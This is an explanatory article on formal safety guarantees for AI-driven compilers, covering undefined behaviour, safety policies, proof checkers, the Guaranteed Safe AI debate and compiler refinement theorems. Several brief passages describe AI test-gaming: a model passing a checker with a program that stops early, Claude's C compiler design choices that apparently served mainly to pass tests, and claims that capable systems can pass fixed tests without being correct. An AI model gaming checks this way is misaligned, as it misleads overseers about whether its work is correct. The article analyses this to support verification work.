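# Formal safety guarantees for AI-driven compilation

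## Compilers, where AI enters them, and what a proof about them is

A compiler translates a source program, usually in a language that people write, such as C or Rust, into a target program, usually machine code for a particular processor. Nearly all software passes through a compiler, and a mistake in the compiler can introduce a fault into a program that was written correctly. Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematical proofs to establish what a program can and cannot do, and researchers have applied it to compilers for decades.

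In an AI-driven compiler, an AI model chooses, proposes or writes some part of the translation, or has written the compiler itself. All of this now happens. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models in compilation. The models are often right but sometimes make mistakes, and a formal safety guarantee is a way to use them despite those mistakes. It is a proof that the code that finally runs never performs an unsafe operation, such as writing outside an array or making a forbidden system call (a request to the operating system). The proof should hold without anyone having to trust the model.

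### From source code to machine code

Here is about the shortest useful function in C:

```c
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, follow this function through two compilers. The front end of a compiler reads the text, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into an intermediate representation, or IR: a simpler language, largely independent of both the source language and the processor. In LLVM, the open-source framework behind the C compiler Clang and the Rust compiler, the first version of the IR is clumsy. It stores both arguments in memory, loads them back and only then adds them. The middle end optimises the IR, and once it has removed the pointless trips to memory, two instructions remain:

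```
define i32 @add(i32 %a, i32 %b) {
  %sum = add nsw i32 %a, %b
  ret i32 %sum
}
```

The label `i32` means a 32-bit integer. The back end then picks instructions for a real processor. On a 64-bit x86 machine the typical result is this assembly code, a readable form of machine code:

```
lea eax, [rdi + rsi]
ret
```

The arguments arrive in the registers `rdi` and `rsi`, and the sum leaves in `eax`.

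Proving that these versions agree requires a semantics for each language, a mathematical definition of what every program in it does when it runs. A common kind of semantics describes the state of the machine (its registers, its memory, the next instruction) and gives a rule for how each instruction changes that state. For the 32-bit sum above, the processor's rule is (a + b) mod 2³². In *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025) write correctness as ⟦target⟧ ≡ ⟦source⟧, where the double brackets denote a program's meaning.

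Plain equality turns out to be too strict, because C leaves some actions without any meaning. Undefined behaviour is an action for which the language definition sets no requirement, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Overflow of a signed integer is the classic case, and the flag `nsw` ("no signed wrap") in the IR above carries that assumption from C into LLVM. The consequences can be nasty:

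```c
int next(int x) {
    if (x + 1 < x) return -1;
    return x + 1;
}
```

The programmer wanted the `if` line to catch the largest possible integer, 2,147,483,647, where adding 1 wraps round to a negative number on ordinary processors. But C sets no requirement for that case, and in every other case `x + 1 < x` is false. An optimising compiler may therefore delete the line, removing a safety check from the target program without breaking any rule. Proofs about compilers for such languages usually aim to show refinement instead of equality, meaning that every behaviour of the target program is one that the source program allows.

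### Solvers, proof assistants and kernels

An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether certain logical formulas about numbers, bits and arrays can be true for some choice of values. It suits small pieces of code. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, give an example from a real LLVM issue report. The code takes an 8-bit number x, shifts the number 4 right by x places and keeps only the lowest bit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, that bit is 1 exactly when x is 2, so the single comparison `x == 2` can replace both instructions. To check the rewrite, one asks the solver for a counterexample:

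x < 8 and lowest-bit(4 >> x) ≠ (x == 2)

The condition x < 8 is needed because LLVM gives no usable result for shifting an 8-bit number by eight or more places. No x satisfies the formula, so the rewrite is correct for every input. If someone had written `x == 3` by mistake, the solver would have returned a value, such as x = 2, at which the two versions differ. LLVM developers use Alive2, a tool that builds such formulas from pairs of IR fragments.

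With one 8-bit input, a person could try all 256 values. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, which would take about 10²² years to try at a billion a second. A solver reasons about the formula instead of running every case, though it can still run out of time or encounter a feature it does not support. Xu and colleagues had to drop tasks on which Alive2 too often failed to give a verdict.

Solvers cannot prove some statements, such as a claim about every program that a compiler will accept. People, and increasingly AI systems, write proofs of these statements in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, which checks them with a small core program called the kernel. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines. He created Lean, so he is not neutral about its merits, but the argument for a small kernel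 does not depend on his opinion. A sound kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, so the tools used to find the proof do not have to be reliable. Because a kernel can itself contain a bug, people have written several. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean.

A proof covers exactly what its statement covers. De Moura describes how Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In February 2026 the theorem applied only to inputs below one gibibyte, a limit Claude had chosen because it made the proof work. In the version that Lean showed in June, the caller sets the size limit instead. Both versions of the theorem guarantee only that the original data is recovered, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation.

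### Four jobs for an AI model

The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts studies by whether the model acts as a selector, a translator or a generator. For safety, it helps to divide the field into choosing optimisations, proposing rewrites, translating whole programs and writing compilers, because a mistake causes different damage in each.

In its most limited role, an AI model chooses which optimisation passes a compiler runs and in what order. A compiler like LLVM has many passes, and this choice affects how fast the target program runs. Ordinary compiler code still carries out the transformations, so a bad choice can make the program slower but not incorrect, provided each available pass is correct.

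That proviso does not always hold. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) had AI agents write a fuzzer, a program that generates random tests, for ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level GPU compiler. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, meaning that it silently produced code whose behaviour the language does not allow. A week later he had about 80, some of them probably due to the same bug. He then spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on agents that only read LLVM's code, and they reported hundreds of plausible bugs. Lebar had examined only about 30 of these when he wrote, and the agents are sometimes wrong. One frightening bug let LLVM split an atomic store, a write that other threads must see whole or not at all, into two ordinary writes. A model that tries unusual sequences of passes may well hit such bugs more often than the default settings do, since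 fewer people have used those sequences.

A model can also propose new rewrites, either for a single program or as a rule inside the compiler. Xu and colleagues tested the second kind. They asked coding agents to implement 19 optimisations that human developers had already added to LLVM, and gave each agent three attempts. They then ran the resulting compilers on up to 1,000 test programs per task and used Alive2 to check the transformations. Incorrect transformations appeared in none of the 19 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, four for Gemini 3 Flash, five for GPT 5.4 and seven for GPT 5.4 mini. The human patches had none. One recurring error was the misuse of flags like `nsw`, which can leave the new code undefined on inputs that the old code handled properly. LLVM's own tests rarely exposed such errors. They also rejected an agent's correct optimisation when its output did not match the expected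 text. All these models are now some way behind the best. But whatever the error rate, a wrong rule in LLVM can do more harm than a wrong rewrite of one program, because it can affect every program that contains the pattern.

A model can also translate the whole program, producing the target program itself without a conventional compiler. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built CompilerEval, a set of 20 small C routines for tasks such as matrix multiplication and image resizing, and asked four models to translate them directly into assembly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts on x86 processors, 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V. Most of the errors were harmless from a safety standpoint because they prevented the code from becoming a runnable program. But the researchers also counted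 1,156 segmentation faults, in which a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and 622 programs that ran and gave a wrong result.

Those models date from 2024, and later ones do better. Fang and colleagues gave models LLVM IR instead of C, from 151 loop-heavy programs. GPT-4o, one of the CompilerEval models, got 3 right, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 69. When DeepSeek-R1 also refined its own instructions from past debugging, its score on a held-out set of 25 rose from 11 to 16, and 14 of those 16 ran faster than Clang's most optimised output. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports 99% accuracy for LEGO-Compiler, which translates programs piece by piece, as long as it does not try to optimise. Current models would very likely score higher on the older tests. However, such scores cannot establish correctness. Fang and colleagues define it as equal behaviour on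 every valid input, but can measure only equal output on some chosen inputs.

### The compiler that Claude wrote

In the last of the four jobs, the AI writes the compiler, which then runs without it. The best-known case is Anthropic's C compiler of February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini ran 16 agents in parallel. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model use cost about $20,000. The compiler builds Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini reports that it relies on the existing compiler GCC for one phase of starting Linux on x86, that the code it generates runs slower than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisation off, and that new features frequently broke old ones late in the project.

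Outside reviewers found more problems. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) found that the compiler accepts many programs that C forbids, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole structures, and that one standard optimisation is in the source code but had no effect in his tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. His main worry was that several design choices served to pass the tests and would not generalise beyond them.

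The compiler researcher John Regehr looked at how often it was wrong. His group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Regehr (2026) cites a first trial in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. One small failing program divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1,119,164,001. This failure fits one of the faults that turned up, in which the compiler treated large unsigned 32-bit numbers as signed when it replaced a division with faster instructions. Read as signed, 3,357,492,005 becomes −937,475,291. If a program used the quotient as an array index, it would write far outside the array even though its source code was safe.

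### Why more testing does not close the gap

Regehr had another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, repair the faults as he found them. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests and as many from Csmith produced no further miscompilation. If n independent random tests all pass, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is about 1 in 67,000. But this figure applies only to programs drawn the way the generator draws them, and an attacker would not draw programs at random. Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain in the parts of C that his tools do not produce.

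Tests can also share a mistake with the code. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude write a small operating system together with the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it. Of 113 defects in the system, 45 raised no error message. One was a faulty multiplication that gave wrong addresses for array elements. A test that wrote to arrays and read them back kept passing because it used the same wrong address both times. The defect surfaced only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had filled in. De Moura objects more generally that a capable enough system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without being correct.

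None of this is specific to AI. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of random testing with Csmith. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently generated wrong code for some valid program. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, came closest to being an exception. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the team on CompCert's "apparent unbreakability" after about six CPU-years of testing. People wrote CompCert, but *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a verified compiler, Axon, that a coding agent produced for a small language.

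Whether the model picks a pass or writes the whole compiler, the task is to prevent unsafe code from running, whatever the model produces.

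## Stating which operations are unsafe

A proof that code never does anything unsafe needs a definition of "unsafe" that leaves nothing to judgement. That definition is the safety policy, a precise statement of which operations or sequences of operations a program may never perform. Here is a C function that stores a value in an array:

```c
void set(int *a, int i, int v) { a[i] = v; }
```

On a 64-bit x86 machine, a compiler typically turns it into this:

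```
movsxd rax, esi
mov    dword ptr [rdi + 4*rax], edx
ret
```

The second instruction writes `v` to the address `rdi + 4*rax`, where 4 is the size of each integer in bytes. If the array has 10 elements and `i` is 12, the write lands eight bytes past the end, and the processor still performs it. The three lines don't contain the array's length, so a policy for machine code has to supply it.

### States, steps and bad states

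The usual method treats the computer as a set of states with a rule for moving between them. A state holds everything that affects what happens next: the memory, the registers and the position of the next instruction. Write s → s′ if one instruction can take the machine from state s to state s′. A run of a program C is then a sequence s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … that begins in a state where C may start. The policy marks some states as bad, namely those in which the next instruction would be an unsafe operation. The definition follows:

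Safe(C) holds if, for every run s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … of C and every i, the state sᵢ is not bad.

"Every run" includes runs on inputs no tester thought of. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues, in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, wrote this definition in the proof assistant Isabelle and applied it to a small assembly language. They attach a formula to each position in a program, and the program is safe if each formula is true whenever a run reaches its position. Their example policy forbids arithmetic overflow, so at an instruction that adds X and Y, the formula requires the result to be a number no greater than a fixed maximum. Every position outside the program has the formula False, which no state satisfies, so a safe program can never jump there.

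The definition also needs a condition on the starting states. For `set`, the condition could be that `rdi` holds the address of an array of n integers and that 0 ≤ i < n. The function is safe with this condition but not without it, so someone still has to prove that every caller of `set` meets it.

Other common policies have the same form:

| Operation | A state is bad if the next instruction … | Information the policy must supply |
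|---|---|---|
| Array access | uses element i of an array of n elements, and i < 0 or i ≥ n | the length of each array |
| Use after free | uses a pointer into memory block b, and b ∉ Live | Live, the blocks that the program has allocated and not yet freed |
| Division by zero | divides by d, and d = 0 | none |
| Unintended jump | jumps to address t, and t ∉ Targets | Targets, the addresses where a jump may land |
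| Forbidden system call | makes system call number k, and k ∉ Allowed | Allowed, the permitted calls |

On x86, dividing by zero triggers a processor exception, but so does dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1, because the answer is one too large for a signed 32-bit integer. A policy meant to exclude such exceptions has to cover both cases. A 64-bit ARM processor raises no exception for either and returns 0 when the divisor is zero, so the same mistake in the source has different consequences on different machines.

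Use after free occurs when a program frees a block of memory and later uses an old pointer to it. By then the system may have reallocated the same address to another part of the program, so a policy that only checked whether the address was in use would allow the access. The policy in the table checks whether the block for which the program originally obtained the pointer is still in use. The mathematics therefore records which block each pointer was obtained for, although a real register contains only the address.

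x86 instructions vary in length, so a program can jump into the middle of one. The processor then decodes the remaining bytes as different instructions, which the compiler did not emit. The set of allowed jump targets must therefore contain only the starts of instructions that the compiler emitted.

On 64-bit x86 Linux, system call 0 reads, 1 writes, 59 starts another program and 60 exits. With Allowed = {0, 1, 60}, a program cannot start another program or open a new network connection, but it can still write to a connection that was already open when it started. To keep data off the network, a policy would also have to restrict the arguments of call 1.

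### Forbidding a sequence of events

Sometimes each operation is harmless by itself and only the order matters. Suppose a program may use the network and may read a secret file, but may not send anything once it has read the secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write a nearly identical policy as a formula. For a run with the events t₀, t₁, t₂, …, it becomes:

there are no i < j such that tᵢ reads a secret file and tⱼ sends to the network.

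Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, turns such a policy into a security automaton, a simple machine that takes in the events of a run one at a time and rejects the run if it ever has no move left. Two states are enough here, which one can call "clean" and "tainted":

- From clean, reading a secret file leads to tainted. Every other event leads back to clean.
- From tainted, every event except a network send leads back to tainted. For a network send there is no move.

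The automaton starts in clean. These two runs contain almost the same events:

| Step | Run A | State afterwards | Run B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read settings | clean | read secret key | tainted |
| 2 | send request | clean | read settings | tainted |
| 3 | read secret key | tainted | send request | none: rejected |
| 4 | write to local log | tainted | | |

The automaton accepts run A, which sent its request before accessing the key. It rejects run B at step 3, even if the request contained nothing about the key.

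The earlier definition of Safe(C) also covers policies of this kind. We add a variable to the machine's state that records whether the automaton is clean or tainted, and mark a state as bad if the variable is tainted and the next instruction sends to the network. This turns a policy about history into a policy about states, so the same proof methods work for both.

The automaton is limited by its definition of a "send". Schneider warns that a program might have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition must include them all. For example, a program that writes to a folder which another program copies to a server has sent something, even if whoever wrote the policy didn't think of it. Mathematics is little help in finding these cases, so someone has to know the system.

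These policies are all safety properties in the technical sense. If a run breaks one, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Formally, a set G of permitted runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is a step i such that σ₀…σᵢ followed by any continuation is also outside G. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, the program might still answer, so no finite part of a run proves a violation. Requiring the answer within a fixed time limit makes it a safety property.

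A program that exits immediately satisfies every policy in the table. Schneider gives a commercial example, a policy under which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except deliver. A seller who takes the money and then stops complies with it. This matters when an AI model writes the code, because a model that has to get its code past a checker could do so by writing a program that stops early. A safety proof therefore doesn't show that the program still does its job.

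### Forbidding an operation or guarding it

A program can meet the array policy by containing the bare store `a[i] = v`, together with a proof that `i` is always in range. Or it can check first:

```c
if (i < 0 || i >= n) abort();
a[i] = v;
```

The proof is easy here because a run reaches the store only if it passes the check, which requires 0 ≤ i < n. Wildmoser and colleagues build this reasoning into their method. They label each step from one position to the next with the condition under which a run takes it, and the proof may use that condition. Without the check, proving safety means tracing `i` back through every caller, which may be difficult, or may fail because some caller is wrong.

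The guard adds a little time to every access, and it stops the program where a memory error would otherwise occur. That is nearly always worthwhile for a web server, and Rust does it by default for array indexing. In software that keeps an aircraft level, stopping could be the worst outcome, so whoever writes the policy has to decide whether stopping counts as safe.

A monitor cannot enforce every policy by stopping the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Time continues after the monitor halts the program, so the deadline still passes. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds.

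An optimising compiler may also delete a programmer's guard, as with the overflow check in the `next` function. The policy therefore has to apply to the target program after the last optimisation. Removing guards can make a program faster, so an AI model that optimises for speed is likely to remove them. This is often correct, because many guards are redundant, but each removal requires a proof that the guard's condition already holds on every run that reaches it.

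A guard may record what the program has done, such as whether it has read a secret. A program that could overwrite this record could hide the read, so Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot write to the automaton's state. He and a colleague built prototypes that extended sandboxing by inserting the automaton directly into x86 and Java machine code, then simplified the inserted checks where analysis showed they were unnecessary.

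### Secrets, and other policies that compare runs

Suppose a program reads a secret bit and prints 0. Has it leaked the secret? The run alone does not settle the matter. If the program prints 0 whatever the bit is, it has revealed nothing. If it would have printed 1 for the other value, it has revealed everything. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare two runs:

for any two runs with the same public inputs, the public outputs are the same, whatever the secret inputs were.

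Clarkson and Schneider call a policy of this more general kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it can depend on all of a program's runs together. Secrecy is one example. Another is a requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

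A monitor that watches one run cannot enforce secrecy exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule, such as the one against sending after reading a secret. If the definition of "send" is complete, this rule stops a program from sending the key over the network, but it also stops a program that reads the key and then sends a harmless greeting. A proof can cover two copies of the program running side by side on the same public inputs but different secrets, where a pair of states is bad if the copies have produced different public outputs. As with a single program, the proof must then show that no run of the pair reaches a bad state.

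Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as an output. If an attacker can measure how long the program takes, the policy should treat running time as a public output. A translation can satisfy refinement and still leak secrets, so compilation must also address secrecy separately.

### Why a sound checker rejects some safe programs

Even with an exact policy, no checker can accept all the safe programs and reject all the others. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

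No algorithm can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Suppose a program P performs only harmless operations, and we add a final line that writes outside an array. The new program is unsafe exactly if P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Even a short loop can be hard to check. For example, a loop could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and write outside an array if it finds one. To classify that loop correctly, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

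Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, and one could in principle check them all, but this is infeasible in practice because a single gibibyte of memory has 2^8,589,934,592 possible contents.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, and soundness determines in which direction. A sound checker never accepts an unsafe program, so it must reject some safe ones. This code would defeat a simple checker:

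```c
int a[2];
unsigned x = read_input();
a[(x * x) % 4] = 0;
```

A program that writes to a two-element array at index n² mod 4 stays in bounds for every whole number n, because the square of a whole number always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. A checker that tracks only the range of each value rejects this program, because it can establish only that the index lies between 0 and 3. An SMT solver would prove that the write is in bounds, but every improved checker still rejects some other safe program.

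Rejecting some safe programs is less of a problem for an AI-driven compiler, because the compiler needs only one good translation of each source program to pass the checker. If the checker rejects a translation, the model can write it more simply, add a guard or supply a certificate with the missing argument. With a certificate, the checker only has to check a proof, which an algorithm can always do, instead of finding one. Some safe programs will still have no proof in the checker's logic. Rejecting safe programs leads to slower code or more attempts, but it never lets an unsafe program through.

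### How far "unsafe" can stretch

All the policies so far are about what happens inside a computer. People who worry about powerful AI care more about what happens in the outside world, and some of them want proofs about that too.

Proof kernels are useful because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes little compute. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on this fact and proposes hardware that would refuse to act unless it received a proof that the action meets a specification. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

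Someone has to write down what these proofs must establish. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave this to people, with help from AI, and suggest starting with easier tasks than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as computer security. They think it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That seems optimistic, because "gaining access" has the same problem as "send". The specification covers only those ways into the computer that its model includes, and an attacker will look for others.

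*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea a general structure. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Without a world model, a proof could relate only inputs to outputs, but people care about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately use "safety" more broadly than Schneider does. For example, a rule that an AI must never harm a person would require formal definitions of harm and causation. They admit that neither is easy to define, but point to theoretical proposals for both.

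They accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, rather than requiring certainty. Their historical argument comes from civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

A safety proof for compiled code relies on a world model (the semantics of the processor), a specification (the safety policy) and a verifier (the proof checker). This works because engineers design processors to behave as their manuals describe, but nobody has a comparable description of a human body or a society.

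Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, bases his objection on this difference. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is a proof about a simplified model of it. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code. They had no proof that the lander would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

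Dickson thinks the outlook is much worse for biology. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. It would also require knowing the starting state of the body, and in 2024 a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. He expects AI to help with finding proofs but much less with building models and collecting data, at least until it is far beyond human level, which he considers too late. He was right about finding proofs, but his forecast about models is harder to judge, because an AI that is good at mathematics may not be good at working out which features of a cell a model can leave out.

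Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for more. For example, a model that establishes only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. Program checkers work the same way. The simple checker above was sound even though it allowed for remainders of 2 and 3, which never occur.

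Her biological example avoids simulating the body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a sound checker rejects some safe programs.

The logic of this reply is good, but the example is weak. An overapproximation supports a proof only if someone can show that it covers everything, and biologists are a long way from showing this for protein interactions. The test would also miss dangers other than infection, such as DNA that codes for a toxin. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes this sort of proposal as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

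Ammann also proposes to monitor the real system while it runs and to hand control to a simple backup controller if the data depart from the model. This is the run-time guard again, with a fallback in place of `abort()`. One commenter on Ammann's post objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, and calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The objection to monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model and it makes sense to check that the model still fits. A harder question, from another comment, is how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. Ammann herself considers the method a poor fit for chatbots and for most problems that depend on what individual people do. She is more hopeful about electrical grids and supply chains.

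Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. He shows that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is not very worrying for compiled code, because SMT solvers routinely handle NP-complete problems, and practical cases are often much easier than the worst ones.

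### Device commands as a middle ground

A reader's reply to Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues had also made narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. This can be a policy of the same kind as the one for system calls:

a state is bad if the next command is to synthesise a sequence s, and s contains a sequence on the forbidden list.

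The policy does not require simulating a human body, because it concerns what the machine's software commands and not what the DNA would do to a person. The drawback is that the list may be incomplete. A customer might also order two harmless-looking halves from two different machines and join them, which no policy for a single machine can prevent. Dickson's objection that a buyer may not know whether the synthesiser on the bench is the one in the proof applies here too. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that this requires hardware that can be trusted.

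Memory errors are the best case for formal proof, because they happen entirely inside the machine whose semantics the proof uses. Critics mostly agree with advocates on this. Dickson wants work on verifying code to continue, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

Even in software, a proof cannot rule out all harm. A program might send ordinary requests, each allowed by the policy, that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The policy can restrict which servers the program contacts, but a proof that the requests won't damage a server would need a model of that server, including its bugs.

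Since 2025, the largest project in this line of work, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards software. ARIA (2025) announced in November that the programme, then led by Dalrymple, would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead build more powerful general tools for verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page later reported that the programme was shifting its applications' main focus from physical systems to cybersecurity.

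In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann (2026) sets out the new plan. Her reasons are that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely; she does not say that the critics were right. She also sees unusually strong potential in cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that proofs help. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert teams, including attacks on a manned helicopter. She lists compiler verification as a possible application.

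The plan still includes power grids and medical devices as later targets. It would specify harm as an upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to read carefully.

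## Choosing the theorem and listing what must be proved

Once a safety policy defines which operations are unsafe, the next step is to choose what to prove about the compiler. Several theorems could be called safety guarantees, but they make different assumptions about the source program and leave different gaps.

Much of the vocabulary comes from CompCert, the verified C compiler. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy writes S ⇓ B if program S can execute with observable behaviour B. A behaviour records the program's input and output operations, such as system calls, and whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation. Leroy calls a program safe if it cannot go wrong. Here "safe" already refers to the policy, so Defined(S) means that S cannot go wrong, and Safe(C) means, as before, that no run of C reaches a bad state. Accept(S,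 C) means that the compiler, or a checker attached to it, releases C as a translation of S.

| Theorem | In symbols, for all S and C | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Output safety | Accept(S, C) ⇒ Safe(C) | Every accepted program obeys the policy |
| Refinement | Accept(S, C) and Defined(S) ⇒ for all B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B) | If the source cannot go wrong, the target does only what the source allows |
| Safety preservation | Accept(S, C) and Safe(S) ⇒ Safe(C) | A safe source yields a safe target |
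| Robustly safe compilation | Accept(S, C) and (for all A, Safe(A[S])) ⇒ (for all A′, Safe(A′[C])) | If the source stays safe next to any other code, so does the target |

In the last row, A[S] is S linked with other source-language code A, and A′[C] is C linked with other target-language code A′.

Output safety is the most direct of these, and it requires nothing of the source program, which may have bugs. It also allows C to be unrelated to S. Refinement relates the two programs, but gives safety only when combined with facts about S. Safety preservation is looser than refinement. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, imagines an application that must print a prime number. If S prints 7 and C prints 11, the compiler has preserved that requirement without refining the source. This leaves more room for optimisation, but changing the requirement may mean redoing the proof.

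### How refinement yields safety

Suppose the policy concerns observable events, such as which system calls a program makes. Three facts are enough to show that the target obeys it:

1. S cannot go wrong.
2. Every behaviour of S obeys the policy.
3. C refines S.

Take any behaviour B of the target, so that C ⇓ B. Facts 1 and 3 give S ⇓ B, and by fact 2, B obeys the policy. Since B was arbitrary, every behaviour of C obeys the policy. The argument does not depend on which policy we chose, so one proof of refinement works for every policy about observable behaviour, including policies that people write later.

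Proving refinement directly is awkward because the proof must start from a run of the target and reconstruct a run of the source. Leroy avoids this when both languages are deterministic, meaning a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. It is then enough to prove the reverse direction, that if S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong, then C ⇓ B. Since C has only one behaviour, it cannot have another that S lacks.

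The derivation fails without fact 1. If S can go wrong, the premise of the refinement formula is false, and the formula holds for any C. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* illustrates this with a program that declares an array of two elements, `t[0]` and `t[1]`, and then stores 1 in `t[2]`. The store may harmlessly write to unused space. It may overwrite the return address of `main`, where execution should continue when the function ends, so that the processor continues at address 1 instead. Or the compiler may delete the store because nothing uses the array. All three outcomes are consistent with CompCert's proof.

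### The check that GCC deleted from Linux

In 2009 this gap led to a real vulnerability. The tun driver, which lets Linux programs create virtual network interfaces, contained these lines:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
unsigned int mask = 0;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2015), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, describe C code that read through the pointer `tun` before checking whether it was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C, so GCC inferred from the first read that `tun` could not be null and deleted the check as redundant.

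The kernel normally forbids access to the memory page at address zero, so a null `tun` would only have stopped the process at the first line. But if an attacker made that page accessible, the read succeeded and the function continued, because the compiler had removed the check that should have ended it. CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) records that local users could gain privileges this way on kernels 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 compiled without GCC's `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` option.

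GCC's output refines the source. For every non-null `tun`, the code does the same thing with or without the check, and for a null `tun` the C standard requires nothing. A checker that follows the standard should also accept this deletion if an AI model makes it.

According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2009-1987 null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009), whose title swaps two digits of the flaw's number, the kernel developers moved the read below the check and turned on the GCC option in version 2.6.30.2. In the theorem, the option changes the source language. A null pointer becomes an ordinary address that a program might use, so deleting the check is no longer a refinement.

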